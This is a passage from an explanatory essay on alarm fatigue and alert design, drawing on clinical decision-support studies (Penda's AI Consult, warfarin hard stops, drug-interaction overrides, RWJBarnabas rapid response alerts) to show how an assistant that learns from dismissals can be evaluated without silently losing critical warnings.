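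A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

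The trial therefore doesn't show whether patients benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a co-author's estimate that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

NPR also describes a case in which a clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often this happens, but an assistant that hid its middle tier of alerts because people often skipped them would lose warnings like this one.

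### Warnings that people can't dismiss

A busy clinician can acknowledge a red alert with one click, without reading it. A hard stop prevents this. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals, which Strom and colleagues had published in 2010. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic that Pablo Garcia received in the UCSF overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

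The trial randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the danger. The alert blocked the order and displayed instructions to contact the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed. Clinicians could also override the alert by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a certain kind of pneumonia, but they did so only seven times.

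Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 57% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, they did so on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, so even a hard stop may become less effective over time.

However, the alert also interfered with the care of four of the 52 patients whose orders set it off. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the hospitals' ethics board, which had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert, considered the delays serious enough to end the trial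 early.

Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert's harm outweighed its benefit, because nobody had counted the bleeds it prevented. Removing hard stops is also risky. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, removing them allowed 193 overrides, only one of which was appropriate. If the patients in the other 192 cases received the drug, and harm followed 9.4% of the time, as it did after inappropriate overrides in general, about 18 patients would have been harmed. A hard stop would have prevented this while wrongly blocking one order. It seems justified there, even if the delay to that one order had been serious.

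How often people are right to continue therefore matters most. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. An assistant might similarly refuse to delete the only copy of a folder until the user confirms its name. Confirming the name takes seconds, whereas getting past the hard stop in Philadelphia usually required a phone call.

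A milder safeguard is to let people dismiss a warning without affecting whether it appears again. The assistant could warn about a failing backup every week until a test restore succeeds, however often the user closes the warning. This keeps the assistant from learning to stay quiet, but people may still ignore the warning. Ordinary drug alerts already work this way, and clinicians often override more than 90% of them. Designers would have to keep the list of protected warnings short and remove any that are mostly wrong.

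### Checking a sample of dismissals

For everything outside that list, the assistant can still learn from dismissals, but it needs better labels than clicks, and expert review is one source. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those cases. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, compared with about 12% of the software's alerts.

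At those rates, 1,000 reviews would produce 32 recommendations and 25 changes. If each review took ten minutes, each change would require nearly seven hours of work. That is far too much for meeting reminders but could be worthwhile for dangerous drug combinations. The evaluation also identified fixes that would take less work. Prescribing two types of blood thinner together caused half of the alerts, and the software produced some false alarms because it checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period.

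An assistant's developers would need to review only a sample of dismissals, but they should sample each kind of message separately. Suppose users dismiss 9,900 suggestions and 100 security warnings. A random sample of 200 dismissals would include only about two security warnings. Reviewers could instead check 100 suggestions and all 100 warnings. If they found that 2 of the suggestions and 30 of the warnings should have been accepted, they would estimate 198 + 30 = 228 mistakes among all 10,000 dismissals. The overall error rate would be only 2.3%, even though users were wrong about 30% of the security warnings.

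Reviewing the most frequently dismissed messages is quicker and is a good way to find nuisances. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. A panel of more than 30 specialists could discuss the worst of them in a single session. But this review would miss an alert that rarely fires and that people usually dismiss by mistake.

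Reviewers should check some accepted warnings too. In the second AI Consult study, an expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had followed the advice fully or in part in at least 484 of those, so a system that counted partial compliance as success would have missed most of the unjustified decisions.

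### Reasons, complaints and recorded facts

Asking users why they dismissed a message takes less work than expert review, but menus of reasons produce poor data. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about alert fatigue. Only five of the studies assessed what happened to patients.

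*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* shows how much a menu of override reasons can miss. In 2023, prescribers at a hospital in Alabama received 101,492 allergy alerts and overrode 98.9% of them. They chose "Allergy information not correct" for fewer than 1% of the overrides. Yet for 52% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug since the hospital recorded the allergy, which suggests that many of these warnings were unnecessary. Doctors told the researchers that they often picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

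Free-text complaints are rarer than thumbs-down ratings but can identify a specific fault. One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult gave a red alert for injections even when clinicians had noted that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A developer can test that complaint and correct the model's instructions, whereas a thumbs-down would show only that the clinician was unhappy with the alert.

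Using facts that don't depend on the user's reaction is better still. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of this. A model trained on those overrides would learn almost nothing about which alerts were false, but the medication record separates the two groups immediately.

The timing of earlier doses matters. For 70% of alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and for 52%, the patient had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. For the remaining 18%, the patient had received it only before the allergy was recorded, so that dose might have caused the reaction. The researchers suggest that the hospital could suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts, but the lower figure is safer. Even a dose given after the allergy was recorded doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, and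 the researchers have not tested what happens when the hospital hides these alerts.

An assistant could use similar facts to stop a warning without consulting its record of dismissals. For example, a calendar may show that a deadline has moved, or a test restore may show that a backup works.

### Learning from withheld messages

Users can't react to messages they never see, so even with better labels for dismissals, the assistant gets no feedback on the messages it withholds. The simplest remedy is to record those messages and check later whether the assistant should have sent them.

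In what Penda called shadow mode, AI Consult ran in the background for clinicians who didn't have access to it and stored its alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues used these stored alerts to find that 40% of those clinicians' visits ended with a red alert. Such records can be routine. At the Mayo Clinic, the software logged 51 million alerts in six months, 93% of which were passive or never displayed.

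Reviewers can use a log of withheld messages to estimate how many the user would have wanted. In the earlier example, the assistant withheld 900 of 1,000 messages, and the share that the user would have accepted could have been anywhere from 4% to 94%. If reviewers check a random 100 of the 900 and find five that the user would have wanted, the best estimate is 45 among the 900, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 102. Adding the 40 messages that the user saw and accepted narrows the range for the whole 1,000 to between 5.5% and 14%.

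The log would contain details about people's health, money or work that they never chose to discuss with the assistant, so developers would need to limit who can read it and how long they keep it. It would also omit dangers that the assistant failed to detect. Testers can look for such failures by creating a problem, such as a broken backup on a test account, and checking whether the assistant warns the user.

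Reviewers can't always tell whether a user would have wanted a message. The assistant can find out by occasionally showing one that it would normally withhold. Suppose it does this at random for 5% of 900 withheld suggestions. The user sees 45 and accepts nine. Each one shown represents 20, so the user would have accepted an estimated 180 of the 900. The drawback is that the user also sees 36 unwanted suggestions. Showing this random sample also lets the assistant recover when a few early dismissals have made it drop a useful message.

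The reverse experiment, randomly withholding critical warnings that the assistant would normally show, would not be acceptable. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 correct warnings of serious dangers a year, and users act on 60% of them. If it withheld 5% at random, 500 people would get no warning, and about 300 of them would have acted on it. Those 500 people may take the assistant's silence to mean that there is no serious danger, and none of them would know that they were in an experiment.

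The assistant also doesn't need the experiment to correct one-sided feedback. It lacks data on the messages it withheld, so it can collect that data by showing more messages. Withholding warnings instead shows how many people would have dealt with the danger anyway.

A trial that hides warnings from some users can be justified before a system is in general use, when nobody knows whether it helps. The SCREEN trial hid sepsis alerts on some wards for this reason. Penda's comparison group also worked without visible alerts, but those clinicians knew they didn't have the tool, and an ethics committee had approved the study. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Korom and colleagues say that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and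 followed them. Once developers have good evidence that a warning works, they can compare wordings or designs instead, so that everyone still gets warned.

### Another channel or another recipient

An assistant could collect less urgent messages in a daily digest, so that ten interruptions become one. A message would then wait 12 hours on average. That delay is harmless for a reminder about a report due next week, but a warning about an email that is about to go to the wrong person would come too late. The assistant should therefore choose between interrupting and using the digest based on how soon the user needs to act, not on how often the user has dismissed similar messages.

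Other warnings are urgent but go to the wrong person. A Mayo Clinic alert fired when a patient wasn't in the right kind of isolation for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. Bedside nurses at the hospital with the most overrides considered the alert outside their job. The reviewers recommended sending it silently to infection control staff. A system that learned from the nurses' dismissals might have stopped sending it to anyone.

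RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, applied this idea to patients who were getting worse. Its software calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review describes three tiers: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. The hospitals decided to send red alerts to a rapid response team of critical care specialists rather than to the patient's own nurse or doctor.

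Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and compared outcomes before and after the change. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of hospital stays in which staff called the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, with no significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

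This is promising, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for risk, so the later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with. Other changes over the same period could also have contributed. The hospitals trained staff and added alerts to the record system as well as notifying the team, and the researchers credit the combination, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who was notified.

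The arrangement also needs enough people to respond. An executive told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the hospitals had to organise full, around-the-clock response teams. To limit the teams' workload, the software holds back alerts about patients already receiving intensive or comfort care (HIT Consultant, 2026). These rules use the patient's situation rather than anyone's clicks. A riskier rule blocks alerts for patients who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a similar six-hour pause. In the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, an eight-hour pause after each sepsis alert made predictions much less accurate.

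If someone keeps closing a warning about a failing backup, a workplace assistant could also send it to the IT department. But most people have no team on call, and they may not want anyone else to see their assistant's warnings. It would be reasonable for the assistant to ask them in advance whom it may contact and about what.

### Evaluating a fictional assistant

Suppose a company introduces an assistant that offers everyday suggestions, warns of critical dangers such as failing backups and missed legal deadlines, and learns from dismissals. The developers log the messages it withholds and identify real dangers independently of the assistant, through test restores, filing records and incident reports. There are 200 critical dangers each quarter.

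| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All messages shown | 10,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Messages accepted | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| Critical warnings shown | 1,800 | 800 | 350 |
| Critical warnings that were correct | 180 (10%) | 120 (15%) | 70 (20%) |
| Correct warnings that users acted on | 108 | 72 | 42 |
| Dangers users noticed without a warning | 4 | 16 | 26 |
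| Dangers nobody dealt with | 88 | 112 | 132 |

The assistant's sensitivity has fallen from 90% (180 of 200 dangers) to 35% (70 of 200), and the number of dangers that nobody dealt with has risen by half. A dashboard limited to messages shown would leave out both changes and make this look like a success, because the assistant interrupts people half as often, they accept a larger share of its messages, and the positive predictive value of its critical warnings has doubled.

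Reviewers could find the cause in the log of withheld messages. In the third quarter, the assistant withheld 1,450 critical warnings that it would have shown in the first, and 110 of them were correct. If reviewers checked a random 150 of these, they would expect to find about 11 correct warnings. At ten minutes per warning, the review would take 25 hours. Reviewers would need the independent checks to find the other 20 dangers, which the assistant never detected.

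The developers can check for alarm fatigue using the measure that Ray and colleagues propose, a sustained fall in appropriate responses, with the first quarter as the baseline. If they count only correct warnings, for which the appropriate response is to act, the rate is 60% in all three quarters (108 of 180, 72 of 120 and 42 of 70), so by this measure users have not become fatigued.

That result is useful even though it doesn't reveal the missing warnings. If the developers divide the same responses by all 200 dangers, the rate falls from 54% to 36% and then 21%. By comparing the two rates, they can tell that users respond to warnings as well as before, but the assistant now gives too few. The developers should restore the critical warnings and stop dismissals from affecting them.

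The opposite problem would produce the same number of responses. Suppose the assistant had kept giving 180 correct warnings each quarter, but users had acted on 108, then 72, then 42. The rate proposed by Ray and colleagues would have fallen from 60% to 23%, while sensitivity would have stayed at 90%. The developers would need to find out why users were responding less, and sending more warnings could make the problem worse.
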